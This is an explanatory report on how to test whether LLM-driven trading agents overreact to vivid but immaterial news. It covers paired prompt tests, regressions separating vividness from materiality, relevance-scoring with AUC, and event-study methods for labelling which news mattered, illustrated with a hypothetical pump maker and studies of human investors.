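# Testing whether news-reading AI trading agents overreact to vivid but irrelevant events

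## How AI agents trade on news, and how vivid news misleads investors

A news-reading agent is a program that passes news and market data to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, and turns the model's answer into an investment recommendation or an order to buy or sell. Trading firms had software that reacted to news long before language models existed, but those programs mostly counted positive and negative words or extracted figures from announcements in a standard format. A language model can process any text, including an earnings report, a rumour or an account of a celebrity wedding, and will usually produce a fluent answer about what it means for a share price.

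How much a news item should move a share price depends on its materiality, which is how much it should change a reasonable estimate of what the company is worth. Salience is how strongly the item draws attention, through drama, emotion, familiarity, repetition or presentation. An explosion at a company's only factory is both salient and material, but plenty of news is high on one and low on the other. An agent overreacts when it changes its forecast or its position by more than an item's information justifies. If the item carries no information about the company's value, any systematic change is an overreaction, however small.

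### One headline, from feed to order

Suppose lightning splits the sign outside the headquarters of a company that makes industrial pumps. A passer-by films it, the video spreads, and thirty news sites run the story. A new sign will cost a few thousand dollars. The same morning, the company discloses that its banks have raised the interest rate on its loans, which will reduce profits for years, and one newswire reports this in two sentences. An agent that follows the stock should respond to the rate increase and ignore the lightning strike.

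Both items reach the agent through a feed, where stories about the lightning outnumber stories about the other item thirty to one. Unless someone has removed the duplicates, one event looks like a series of separate developments at the company. Some feeds are designed to pick out stories that are attracting attention. The American retail broker Robinhood (2026) announced data subscriptions for its customers' agents, including an $8-a-month "Viral Stocks Detector" that tracks stories emerging from social-media chatter.

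A busy company can generate more news items in a day than a developer will want to pay a model to read, so a filter selects a few, or a second model summarises them in a paragraph. A filter that ranks stories by the number of mentions will favour the lightning strike. A summary can favour it in a way that is harder to notice, by keeping the flash and the crowd but omitting a spokesman's confirmation that the factory was still shipping pumps.

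The news items that remain after filtering go into the prompt, the text that the model receives along with its instructions. The developer decides whether an item comes first or last, whether the word "BREAKING" stays in, and whether the model gets the headline or the whole article. The wording of the question also matters, because asking only whether the news is good or bad for the stock implies that it must be one or the other.

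The model then gives its judgement, perhaps as a label, a score or a forecast. Language models learn from human writing, and financial journalists usually mention a price move when they describe a dramatic event at a company. A model could easily have learned a stronger link between dramatic events and price moves than exists in markets.

An analysis agent ranks, scores or summarises news and leaves the decision to a person or another program, while a trading agent also places orders. Wang and Saxena (2026) make a similar distinction between "trader agents" and "alpha miner agents" in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, where they review fifteen academic designs. Alpha is the return left after subtracting what exposure to the market and to common investment styles would have earned, and alpha miners search text and numbers for signals that might produce it. Wang and Saxena note that, in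 practice, the miners often supply signals to the traders. An analysis agent that gives too much weight to a vivid but irrelevant event can therefore influence trades without placing any orders itself.

A trading agent next converts the judgement into a position size. If the program scales the trade to the model's stated confidence, a more emphatic answer about the lightning produces a larger trade. Many recent systems use separate agents as analyst, researcher, manager and trader, each passing its conclusions along. If two analysts both mention the lightning, the manager receives it twice from what look like independent sources. Seven of the fifteen designs come with released code, and Wang and Saxena found no position limit outside the language model in any of them to cap such a trade. They also found no code for sending orders to a market, so other software would have to execute the agents'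 decisions.

Commercial products do send orders. By default, Robinhood asks the customer to approve each trade, but the customer can turn this off. Approval offers some protection, though the lightning video may have influenced the customer too. The company also plans a feature called Loops, a standing instruction that the agent carries out repeatedly, around the clock. An agent told to check the news every morning could read the same story each day for as long as it stays in the feed.

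Swapping one headline for another inside a prompt therefore tests only the model's judgement and what follows from it. A test must start at the news feed to detect the advantage that the lightning story gained from thirty copies and a popularity filter.

### What vivid news does to human investors

The lightning is a concern because human investors do not reliably ignore such events. The best-known case is EntreMed, a small American biotechnology company. On a Sunday in May 1998, the New York Times ran a front-page article about two of the company's experimental drugs, which had made large tumours in mice shrink and disappear. EntreMed's shares had closed at about $12 the previous Friday. On Monday they reached $85 and closed at $51.81, according to the Los Angeles Times article *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*.

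Nature had published the potential breakthrough more than five months earlier, and several newspapers, including the New York Times, had reported it then. The shares rose 28% at the time, to $15.25, a gain of a little over three dollars. A front-page article repeating the result later added about forty dollars. EntreMed's chief financial officer told the Los Angeles Times that the jump came from the article making more people aware of the research, not from new findings. A stock analyst blamed the words "cure for cancer", saying that "once the public saw that, people got overly excited".

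Shares in other biotechnology companies rose as well. EntreMed's price did not promptly fall back, and it closed above $30 in each of the three following weeks. A tester who waits for the market to correct itself before calling a reaction excessive would have missed this one for some time. The main change between November and May was the prominence of the story. The same facts cannot justify both prices, though one could argue that investors had simply overlooked the news in November and that the May rise was the correction.

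EntreMed is famous because it is an extreme case, so larger samples matter more. Paul Tetlock's 2011 paper *All the News That's Fit to Reprint* measured how stale a story was by how closely its text resembled earlier stories about the same company. Share prices moved less on stale stories than on fresh ones, so investors recognised some of the repetition. But the moves that followed stale news tended to reverse over the next week, as one would expect if part of the reaction was a mistake.

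*When Can the Market Identify Old News?* (Anastassia Fedyk and James Hodson, 2023) compared plain reprints with articles that combine old facts from several sources. Finance professionals in the experiment were more likely to mistake the combinations for new information. In data from the Bloomberg terminal, a news and trading system that many professionals use, the combinations also produced larger price moves and larger reversals than the reprints. When an AI agent condenses ten old articles into a new paragraph, it produces the kind of text that these professionals found hard to recognise as old.

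Attention also affects which stocks people consider. *All That Glitters*, a 2008 study of brokerage records by Brad Barber and Terrance Odean, showed that individual investors are net buyers of stocks that catch the eye, such as those in the news or with extreme price moves the day before. Barber and Odean's explanation is that buyers have thousands of stocks to choose from and tend to consider the ones they notice, whereas sellers usually choose among the few they already own. If agents behave similarly, vivid but irrelevant news would do more harm to an agent that is looking for stocks to buy than to one that manages a fixed portfolio.

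Professional analysts have a related weakness with some kinds of information. Ke (2024), in *Analysts' Belief Formation in Their Own Words*, matched more than 1.1 million company research reports with their accompanying earnings forecasts. Ke used a language model to separate the facts in each report from the analyst's opinions and sort the facts by topic, then tested whether forecast changes that followed each kind of information later proved too large or too small. In long-term forecasts, analysts overreacted to information about business operations, corporate management and the wider economy. Their overreaction to information about profitability was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

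Reports tended to describe the first group of topics in words, with fewer numbers. Ke therefore suggests that analysts may remember qualitative stories better than statistics and recall them more easily when making a forecast. The evidence is consistent with this explanation, but it comes from reports that analysts chose to write, and the topics differ in more than their share of numbers. In short-term forecasts, analysts instead underreacted to five of the six topics tested, changing their forecasts by too little, so this record does not show that people simply overreact to stories.

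Vivid news can also cause underreaction by drawing attention away from other news. *Driven to Distraction* (David Hirshleifer, Sonya Lim and Siew Hong Teoh, 2009) compared days on which few companies announced earnings with days on which many did. On crowded days, prices responded less at first to a company's earnings surprise, then drifted further in the same direction as investors caught up. In the pump maker example, an agent could pass a test with the lightning story alone by leaving its position unchanged, but still underreact to the notice about the loans on a real morning because the lightning story distracted it.

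Testing is needed to show how much of this carries over to language models, which may not react to news as people do. A model doesn't get tired after eighty headlines, and a developer can have a program compare each story with everything the feed carried in the past year. But the model learned from text that people wrote, much of it by and for investors who have these habits, and the filters in front of it deliberately limit which stories it sees, just as limited attention does for people.

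### ChatGPT as a reader of headlines

*Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) established headline reading by language models as a research subject, and its results give some reason for optimism about the models' general competence. Lopez-Lira and Tang gave ChatGPT headlines and asked whether each was positive, negative or neutral for the company's share price. Their sample covers 4,123 American stocks from October 2021 to May 2024. The version they tested had a training cutoff of September 2021, meaning its training data contained no text from after that date, so it could not have read about the outcomes.

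Portfolios built from the answers of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when the study first appeared, moved in the predicted direction on about 90% of days. This figure describes whole portfolios, in which the noise of individual stocks partly cancels out, so it does not mean that GPT-4 was right about 90% of headlines. It also covers only the first reaction to the news, which is over before anyone using the method could trade.

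An investor might capture only the drift over the next one or two trading days. Lopez-Lira and Tang measured it with a backtest, a replay of past markets in which the strategy trades as if the outcome were unknown. The strategy bought stocks with good scores, sold short those with bad ones and rebalanced daily. It earned an average of 34 basis points (0.34%) a day before trading costs, or $34 a day on $10,000. The result held up when they used abnormal returns, meaning a stock's return minus the return expected from the market's move. If a stock that normally moves in step with the market falls 3% on a day when the market falls 2%, its abnormal return is minus one percentage point.

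A return of 34 basis points a day would compound very quickly, so it needs to be checked against trading costs. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit the pattern, which was strongest in small stocks and after bad news. The pattern also weakened over time. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment divided by the variability of its returns, fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. In the paper's October 2025 version, they treat the decline as suggestive evidence that investors had adopted language models and that prices had become more efficient as a result. That is plausible, but the 2021 figure covers only one quarter, and other things changed in markets over those years.

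For testing overreaction, the study's measure of accuracy is a bigger problem than its profits. The 90% figure measures how well a model predicts the market's response, not how well it judges what the news is worth. A model that called the EntreMed front page good news would have been counted as correct on that Monday in 1998. The data set also consists of headlines relevant to the companies in it, so it provides little test of whether the model can ignore an irrelevant story. The drift shows that investors, on average, reacted too little to the news that GPT-4 scored. It occurred especially after insider share dealings and specialised conference presentations, while prices absorbed earnings reports and clinical trial results almost at once. These findings don't rule out overreaction to an event such as a lightning strike.

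### Who was using such agents in late 2026

Small investors can now easily hand this kind of reading to an agent. In May 2026 Robinhood began letting technically minded customers connect their own agents to its trading platform, and by 29 September more than 150,000 had opened accounts to do so. That day it announced agents inside its ordinary app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, put the potential audience at roughly 29 million customers and reported that eToro, Public and Coinbase also let users connect their own agents.

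Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" on Robinhood's platform nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood says that agents use its tools that often, and the tools include sources of market data. That is about 200 uses a day for each of the 150,000 accounts, which sounds much more like checking prices than trading.

On Robinhood's October earnings call, as translated in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), chief executive Vlad Tenev said agentic accounts held over $250 million and the in-app features were at an early stage. That was less than a tenth of one percent of all customer assets, which were given on the same call as nearly $400 billion.

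Professional firms have been quicker to adopt the models than to let them trade. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported in late November that nearly half of the firms in a survey of capital markets had generative AI in production, though, as the title indicates, few let it act alone. Human traders expect that to continue for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents, according to *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026). At such firms, vivid news is more likely to influence trades through an analysis agent's summary that a human trader reads than through an agent's own trades.

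Retail customers are the ones who can let an agent trade unattended, and price will influence which model they choose. In the demonstration Roberts watched, the options were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Robinhood is offering Luna, the lower-end model, free until the end of the year and charging for the others, so results from testing the strongest model available may not apply to the agent a typical customer uses.

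## How overreaction to irrelevant news is defined and measured

Suppose a news-reading agent owns shares in the pump maker and sells some on the morning of the lightning strike. The sale alone does not show that it overreacted to the lightning. The agent may have treated the broken sign as a threat to profits. It may have responded to the notice about the loans, which does matter, but sold more than a higher interest rate justifies. It may have acted on a false post that the lightning had burned down the factory. Or the sale may be unrelated to the news, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Only the first two of these faults are overreaction, and a developer would fix each of the four differently.

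### False reports and random variation

An agent that sells because it believes a report that a factory has burned down may have judged the report's importance correctly but failed to check whether it was true. *Frontier Financial Judgement* (Harris, 2026) treats accuracy and importance separately, because an accurate article can still repeat old disclosures or report details of no economic importance.

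Wang and Saxena's experiment mainly tests whether models believe false reports. They gave three models a position of 300 shares and, in half the cases, an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they saw the report, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the shares. A real investigation could justify a large sale, so the problem is how readily the models accepted the claim.

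Wang and Saxena also replayed hoaxes that had moved real markets. Luna kept its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about a 2013 tweet from the hacked Associated Press account and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. In 307 of those 318 answers, it cited the need for confirmation. But it always sold all its shares in response to the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes in 2000. Requiring a second source might protect an agent from hoaxes like these, but it would not help with the lightning strike, which every source would confirm.

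Random variation is harder to remove. A model's answers may still differ between runs even when its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, is zero. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) attributes this to tiny rounding differences in the computation and to the way some models route text through different parts of the network. In a long backtest, one different early trade changes the agent's holdings and can alter every later decision. As *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) puts it, "One run of an agent is one sample." A tester should therefore compare single decisions that start from identical conditions, and repeat each one many times.

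### The paired test

A paired test runs the same decision twice and changes only the news item. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to benchmark cognitive biases in language models. Every question appears once with a possible bias trigger and once without it, and the difference between the answers measures the bias.

For a trading agent, the tester saves everything the agent can see, including prices, cash, holdings, instructions and the rest of the day's news, and records the position it chooses. The tester then restores those conditions, adds the vivid immaterial item and records the position again. In a further run, a dull immaterial item of the same length takes its place in the prompt. The calculation is:

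> effect of vividness = (position with vivid item − position with no item) − (position with dull item − position with no item)

An agent might put 10% of its capital in the pump maker when it sees neither item, 7% after reading about the lightning, and 9.5% after reading an equally long notice that the company has changed its stationery supplier. The lightning story lowers the position by 3 percentage points and the stationery notice lowers it by 0.5, so vividness accounts for 2.5 points of the drop. Each figure should be an average over many runs.

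The position with no item cancels out of the subtraction, but without it a tester can misread which item caused the difference. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), every model chose a premium product more often after a cue about pleasure than after a cue about practicality. The neutral version showed that the gap came largely from the practical cue, which made the models less likely to choose a premium product they already favoured. In the trading test, the stationery notice might likewise have reassured the agent. The run with no item also shows that the notice moved the position by half a point, which is an overreaction if it persists over enough runs.

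The dull item is necessary because models also respond to harmless changes in a prompt. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Rewording a sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so little of that change can be attributed to gender. In another medical experiment, with two Llama 3.1 models, 14 of 24 comparisons showed more change than reruns of the same prompt would produce, but only two of those 14 showed more change than a paraphrase would.

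The amount of changed text also matters. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of the text that a paraphrase altered from 5% to 60%, the rate at which the smaller Llama model changed its answers to one question rose from 6% to 14%. A test that uses a long story about lightning therefore needs an equally long dull story as a control. These are older models answering medical questions, so the percentages may not apply to trading agents, but the control is still necessary.

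Wang and Saxena's experiment had no neutral headline, such as one about stationery, as a control. When they replaced the investigation with a cut in profit guidance or a chief executive's resignation, Luna and DeepSeek mostly sold on those too. Because every headline was bad news, the results cannot show whether the models would also have sold after a neutral one.

The two items also need careful writing. *Framing Matters* (2026), a study of how wording affects models' decisions, rewrites the same option in two ways. The vivid version uses present-tense verbs and an immediate scene, while the dull one uses detached, abstract language. Both must keep the same actions and the same people or things, and neither may expand on the consequences. For example, a version of the lightning story that adds a cracked factory wall describes a different event. This method tests only style, so testing repetition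 requires a separate comparison between one copy of a story and thirty.

A coarser control can test the agent's use of news as a whole. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) describes runs in which each stock receives another company's headlines, rewritten to use the receiving stock's alias. The amount and style of news stay the same, so this control tests whether relevant content improves the agent's decisions, though it does not test whether vividness distorts them.

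### Why the direction of a change matters

A signed change records direction, so a three-point cut in a position counts as −3. An absolute change records only size, which is useful for detecting moves in either direction, but random variation inflates it. If an item has no effect and the agent's position varies between runs in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the signed difference between two runs averages zero, while the absolute difference averages 2/√π, or about 1.13 points. Repeating the test does not reduce that average.

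Subtracting the absolute change caused by a dull item removes this false effect, but it also hides much of any real effect. If the lightning story lowers the position by half a point, the average absolute change rises only from 1.13 to 1.20. That difference of 0.07 is about a seventh of the real effect, whereas signed changes recover all of it on average.

Averaging signed changes can also miss overreaction, because the changes cancel out if vivid stories make the agent buy half the time and sell half the time. A tester can often prevent this by deciding beforehand which way each story would push a credulous reader and counting moves in that direction as positive. When no direction is obvious, as with a celebrity wedding, it is better to measure absolute changes and compare them with those that follow a dull control story.

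The test should still look for drops in buying as well as rises. People tend to buy more of a stock that suddenly becomes highly visible, but when Garcia simulated this with language-model agents in *Too Smart to be Human* (2026), their buying fell by 45%. Garcia attributes most of the fall to scepticism. However, the simulated burst of attention also came with higher trading costs, which agents meant to chase popular stocks cited in 61.1% of their explanations for holding. Because attention and trading costs rose together, the 45% fall does not measure the effect of attention alone.

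It also helps to record position sizes or probabilities, not just the words "buy", "hold" and "sell". Yang and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping the person's gender reversed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. But the model's underlying scores clearly shifted away from "professor" when the person became a woman. A trading agent that still answers "hold" after the lightning strike may similarly have moved closer to selling.

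### Separating vividness from materiality

A test that uses only immaterial news cannot show whether an agent gives more weight to drama than to substance. For that, the tester needs dull and vivid versions of both material and immaterial items. A regression, which estimates how much each feature adds to the outcome, can then separate their effects:

> change = a + b(M) × material + b(S) × vivid + b(MS) × material × vivid + error

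The change is the difference from the position with no item, counted as positive in the direction that the item suggests. "Material" is 1 for material items and 0 for immaterial ones, a label that has to come from somewhere other than the agent. "Vivid" is 1 or 0 in the same way. The following invented example gives the average moves in percentage points of capital:

| | Dull | Vivid |
|---|---:|---:|
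| Immaterial | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Material | 2.0 | 6.0 |

The starting value, a, is 0.5, the move after a dull immaterial item. Vividness adds 2.5 points to the move after an immaterial item, so b(S) is 2.5, the same result the paired test would give. Materiality adds 1.5 points to the move after a dull item, so b(M) is 1.5. Adding both effects to the starting value gives an expected move of 4.5 for a vivid material item. The actual move is 6.0, so b(MS), the extra effect of combining vividness and materiality, is 1.5.

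This agent moves 3.0 points on vivid but irrelevant news and 2.0 points on dull but material news, so it would sell more pump shares because of the lightning than because of the loans. This happens whenever b(S) is larger than b(M), even if the agent responds strongly to material news.

The moves on immaterial items, 0.5 and 3.0, are both overreactions. The table does not give the correct move for material items. If the loan notice justifies a sale of two points, the agent sold the right amount on the dull version and three times too much on the vivid one. If it justifies six, the agent underreacted to the dull version. The agent is inconsistent in either case if both versions contain the same facts.

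The error term covers whatever the labels leave unexplained, including differences between stories. A hundred runs of one lightning story are weak evidence of how the agent would treat a product recall or a lawsuit. The statistical analysis should therefore group results that are not independent, because treating every run as separate evidence would make the estimates look more certain than they are. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026), which tested agents around earnings announcements, grouped trades by the day the market reacted, because events on the same day share the same market conditions.

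### How large a reaction should be

Judging whether an agent overreacted to material news requires a standard for how much it should have reacted. In a laboratory task with known odds, Bayes' rule gives the exact change in probability that a piece of evidence justifies. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models' updates with the updates the rule required. A slope of 1 would have meant that the two matched in size, but every model had a slope below 1, so the models changed their beliefs too little. The larger and more capable models came closer to the rule. Testers therefore can't assume that language models overreact by default.

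The form of the evidence can also affect how strongly people react to it. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) estimated the strength of participants' reactions on a scale where 1 is the Bayesian amount. In one group, the estimate was 2.06 when the evidence came as draws from an urn and 3.28 when it came as a story. In another group, whose behavior fitted a different model of updating, the two formats gave almost the same result.

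The true odds for real companies are unknown, but a tester can compare an agent's forecasts with what happened. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) regresses forecast errors (the outcome minus the forecast) on forecast revisions. Suppose that when an agent raises its profit forecast by $10 million, the actual profit tends to fall $4 million short of the new forecast. The slope is then −0.4, and a negative slope indicates overreaction. Ke's test of human stock analysts follows the same logic.

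Another check, which does not require knowing the outcome, is whether an agent's current belief predicts how that belief will change next. A rational agent's belief should not, because the agent would already have adjusted for anything predictable. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this check to models choosing experiments. If high estimates tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, the agent is probably changing its estimates too much each time. An agent whose valuation of the pump maker jumps after every headline and then drifts back would show this pattern. Both checks need a long run of forecasts, so the paired test is still much simpler for immaterial news, where the correct change in estimate is zero.

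### Scoring relevance discrimination

An agent that can tell relevant news from irrelevant news should react more to the relevant news. Testers often measure this with the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, or AUC. To draw the curve, they choose a cut-off, such as a two-point move, and flag every item that moved the agent at least that far. They plot the share of relevant items flagged against the share of irrelevant items flagged (the false-positive rate), and repeat this for every possible cut-off. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen relevant item moved the agent more than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

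If the four averages in the invented example are treated as four separate news items, the agent ranks three of the four material-immaterial pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. The vivid material item (6.0) ranks above both immaterial items, but the dull material item (2.0) ranks above the dull immaterial one (0.5) and below the vivid immaterial one (3.0). If the test had contained only dull items, or only vivid ones, the AUC would have been 1, so a test set written in one even tone could miss the problem entirely.

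The AUC also does not measure the size of the moves. An agent that doubled every trade would keep the same score while risking twice as much on the lightning, so the tester should also report the false-positive rate at the cut-off that triggers a trade. Comparing the agent with a simple rule is also useful. When Wang ranked upcoming earnings announcements by each stock's recent price volatility, the AUC for predicting large falls was 0.62, while agents that could not see the company names reached at most 0.61.

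### Reacting because other investors will

A trader who must close every position by the evening may have a good reason to act on the lightning strike. If other investors are about to sell, selling before them is profitable, even if the pump business is healthy. On this view, an agent that trades on immaterial news may understand the market better than the person testing it.

The EntreMed case supports the objection. A trader who expected the front-page article to excite the public could have bought beforehand and sold at a large profit on the Monday, without believing that the article contained anything new. More broadly, *The Inefficient Pricing of News* (Didisheim et al., 2026) found that investors overreact to ambiguous topics and to those that attract a lot of attention, a pattern a trader could try to exploit.

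Some language-model agents seem to trade in this way. In the simulated markets of *Machine Spirits* (2026), some advanced agents abandoned a value-based strategy when it no longer suited the market. Some models created bubbles, with prices up to 14.9 times the fundamental value. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language-model traders also pushed prices above the fundamental value, which the experiment had fixed at 14. Even when the tester knows exactly what an asset is worth, a purchase above that value does not prove that the agent misjudged the value.

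The tester can deal with most of this by fixing the agent's mandate and horizon before the test and scoring its forecasts of value and price separately. An agent that is supposed to hold shares for five years should ignore tomorrow's market mood, so selling after the lightning strike is an overreaction. An agent that trades within the day may sell, but it should first have forecast a fall in the price. The tester can compare such forecasts with how prices moved after similar stories. If shares typically fall 0.2% after a dramatic but trivial event and the agent forecasts a 3% fall, it has overestimated how much other investors will overreact.

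The short-term trader also has to act before prices adjust. In *Track or Follow?* (2026), a language model's judgements of news had a correlation of 0.119 with abnormal returns around the announcement, but only 0.023 with abnormal returns measured from the first trade after publication. Many of the articles appeared after the company's own filing, and some reported a price move that had already happened. An agent reading them might judge investors' reaction correctly but too late to profit from it.

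Researchers can ask for the separate forecasts in stages. After a fall in a stock's price, Wang asked agents whether the news changed the company's long-run earnings, then how large a one-day fall it justified, and finally whether to buy. But each answer went into the next prompt, so an early mistake could affect the final decision. Putting each question to a separate copy of the agent would make the answers more independent.

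Measuring overreaction requires examining an agent's choices as well as its forecasts, because an agent can hold sensible beliefs and still choose badly. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) judged beliefs by Bayes' rule and choices by expected utility, the standard economic theory of rational choice under risk. Among models from around 2023 and 2024, the larger and more advanced ones generally held more rational beliefs but were more prone to human-like errors on questions about preferences.

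This makes the short-term trader's defence harder to assess, since a trader who changes position without changing their estimate of value could be trading shrewdly or making a mistake. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026), GPT models saw an irrelevant picture and then chose between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that either paid or lost $10. They chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after positive pictures than after negative ones, although their estimates of its chances hardly changed. The payoffs followed fixed odds, so the models could not have been anticipating other investors' reactions.

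A tester can do the same with news by telling the agent that it must hold its pump shares until a buyer takes over the company at a price that depends only on the company's profits. If the agent still sells some shares after the lightning strike, it cannot be selling because it expects other investors to panic.

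## Deciding which news mattered

To score how well an agent tells relevant news from irrelevant news, a tester needs an answer key that labels each item as material or immaterial. For the pump maker, the tester can work out the labels with simple arithmetic. Suppose the company is worth $500 million. A new $5,000 sign costs 0.001% of that. If the higher interest rate cuts annual profit by $1 million, and investors value the company at ten times its annual profit, the loan notice lowers the company's value by $10 million, or 2%.

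A news article rarely shows how much a product recall or a finance director's departure should reduce a company's value. Researchers therefore often look at how the share price moved, using a method called an event study.

### How an event study works

To date the event, the tester finds the earliest moment when investors could have traded on it. News that comes out after the New York market closes at 4 p.m. belongs to the next trading day. Follow-up coverage makes dating harder. In *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026) grouped 4.57 million articles about roughly 3,000 American stocks into stories and found that 55% of the articles were follow-ups to a story already running. A tester who dates an event from a follow-up will look for the price reaction too late.

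Next, the tester estimates how the stock normally moves with the market. A regression on daily returns from before the event gives two numbers. One is a, the stock's average return on a day when the market does not move. The other is b, or beta, which is how many percent the stock tends to move for each 1% move in the market. Aravinthakshan, Srivastava and Nandwani (2026), in *Human Agreement and Return Association Are Not Interchangeable Criteria*, studied shareholder lawsuits and estimated both numbers from 120 trading days that ended ten days before the period in dispute. The events behind the lawsuit therefore could not affect the estimates. The abnormal return (AR) is the stock's actual return (R) minus the return that this relation predicts:

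> AR = R − (a + b × market return)

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the movement of the company's sector as well as the market's, because otherwise a bad day for all pump makers would look like a reaction to one company's news.

If the reaction could take more than a day, the tester adds up the daily abnormal returns over a window, such as the day of the event and the next trading day. Finally, the tester compares the total with the stock's ordinary variation, measured by the standard deviation of its abnormal returns before the event.

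Suppose the pump maker has an a of 0 and a b of 1.2. On the day of the loan notice the market falls 1%, so the expected return is −1.2%. The shares actually fall 3%, which makes the abnormal return −3% − (−1.2%) = −1.8%.

The stock's abnormal returns normally have a standard deviation of 1.5% a day, so this one is 1.2 standard deviations below zero. If they roughly follow a normal distribution, an abnormal return at least this large in either direction would occur on about 23% of days without any news, or more than once in an average week. The tester therefore cannot tell the fall from chance. To pass the conventional 5% significance test, the abnormal return would have to be at least 2.94% in either direction.

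A longer window doesn't necessarily help, because random variation accumulates too. Over five days the standard deviation is 1.5% × √5, or about 3.4%. If investors reacted fully on the first day, the other four days add only noise.

### Why an insignificant return does not prove irrelevance

The 95% confidence interval around the −1.8% runs from −4.7% to +1.1%, so the data are compatible both with no effect and with a loss of nearly 5% of the company's value. If the true effect is the 2% loss calculated above, and the price reflects it immediately, a test on one day's return would detect it only about 27% of the time. In the other 73% of cases, a key that treats insignificant returns as proof of irrelevance would label the notice immaterial and penalise an agent for correctly selling.

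The key also wrongly lists some items as material. Of 1,000 items with no effect, about 50 would pass the 5% test by chance.

Single-day returns make poor labels partly because so much else moves a share price. Dehkordi and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the daily returns of large American companies in the S&P 500 models could explain from the same day's news between January and July 2026. After they removed market and sector movements, Laya-Fin, a small model they had trained on earlier news and returns, explained 0.25% of the remaining variation. d1-ultra, a commercial model released in October 2026, explained 0.82%. A better model might explain more, but much of the variation may have other causes.

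An equivalence test is the proper way to show that an effect is negligible. The tester first sets a threshold below which an effect counts as immaterial, say 0.5% of the share price in either direction, and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. In the usual version, they do if a 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between −0.5% and +0.5%. For a single event at the pump maker, that interval extends about 2.5 percentage points on each side of the estimate, so no single day's return could pass the test.

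Averaging the abnormal returns of many similar events narrows the interval. With 25 independent events, the interval just fits within the limit if the average is almost exactly zero. If the true effect is zero, the tester needs 78 events for an 80% chance of passing, or about 1,900 with a stricter limit of 0.1%.

A tester won't find 78 cases of lightning striking a company sign, so they have to pool a wider category, such as minor accidents at company premises. The result is an average for the category, and an average near zero can hide a few accidents that mattered or a mixture of gains and losses, so the tester should also check whether returns vary more on accident days than on quiet days. Kargarzadeh and colleagues found that even neutral news came with higher volatility on the day it was published.

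As in Wang's earnings tests, pooled events from the same day are not independent, so Kargarzadeh and colleagues resampled whole trading dates 5,000 times to estimate the uncertainty of their averages.

A very large pool also exposes small faults in the market model. The researchers had 364,405 neutral events, and over the month after neutral coverage, shares of the smaller companies in the sample returned 0.92% less than the model predicted. Most of this shortfall had nothing to do with coverage, because the same group also fell short by 0.74% after quiet days with no recent news. A tester who looked only at the neutral events could easily conclude that publicity hurts small companies. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the average return after neutral news from the return after good or bad news, for companies of similar size.

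### When investors get it wrong

Even a perfect measurement of the price reaction would show only what investors did, and they may have overreacted, as they perhaps did to the EntreMed article. If people sell the pump maker's shares after watching the lightning video, the answer key will list the strike as material, and the test will miss the same overreaction in an agent.

*The Inefficient Pricing of News* measures such mistakes by checking whether price moves later continue or reverse. It uses 6.7 million Reuters articles about individual American companies from 1996 to 2022. The researchers used a language model with an added interpretation layer to score the articles on thousands of topics, such as earnings guidance or food recalls, and kept 5,000 topics that matter in finance. They averaged each company's scores by month, predicted those averages from 132 company characteristics, including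 size and profitability, and subtracted the predictions. This removes content that appears whether or not anything has happened, such as mentions of loans in articles about a bank.

For each topic, they then built a portfolio that buys stocks whose news featured the topic unusually heavily and shorts those whose news featured it unusually little. They calculated the correlation between the portfolio's return in the month of the news and its return the next month. A positive correlation means that investors underreacted at first, because prices kept moving the same way, while a negative one means that they overreacted, because prices tended to reverse.

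The correlation was positive for 61% of the topics, which makes underreaction the more common error. It was more positive for topics with negative language and for those full of numbers. It was 0.30 for updates to earnings guidance and 0.15 for food recalls. It was more negative for topics with ambiguous language and for heavily covered topics, such as shares hitting highs or lows during the day (−0.29) and the American government's bank bailouts of the 2008 financial crisis (−0.27).

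Those examples are extreme, and the typical effect of attention is small. The average correlation across all topics was 0.026. Raising attention by one standard deviation, with the other three text measures held constant, lowered it by only 0.003, leaving it slightly positive. Heavier coverage therefore usually goes with slightly less underreaction, and only some topics show overreaction. When the researchers added 14 more text measures, attention was no longer statistically significant, while negative tone, numbers and ambiguity still were. The concreteness of the language, probably the closest of the 18 measures to vividness, had no clear effect.

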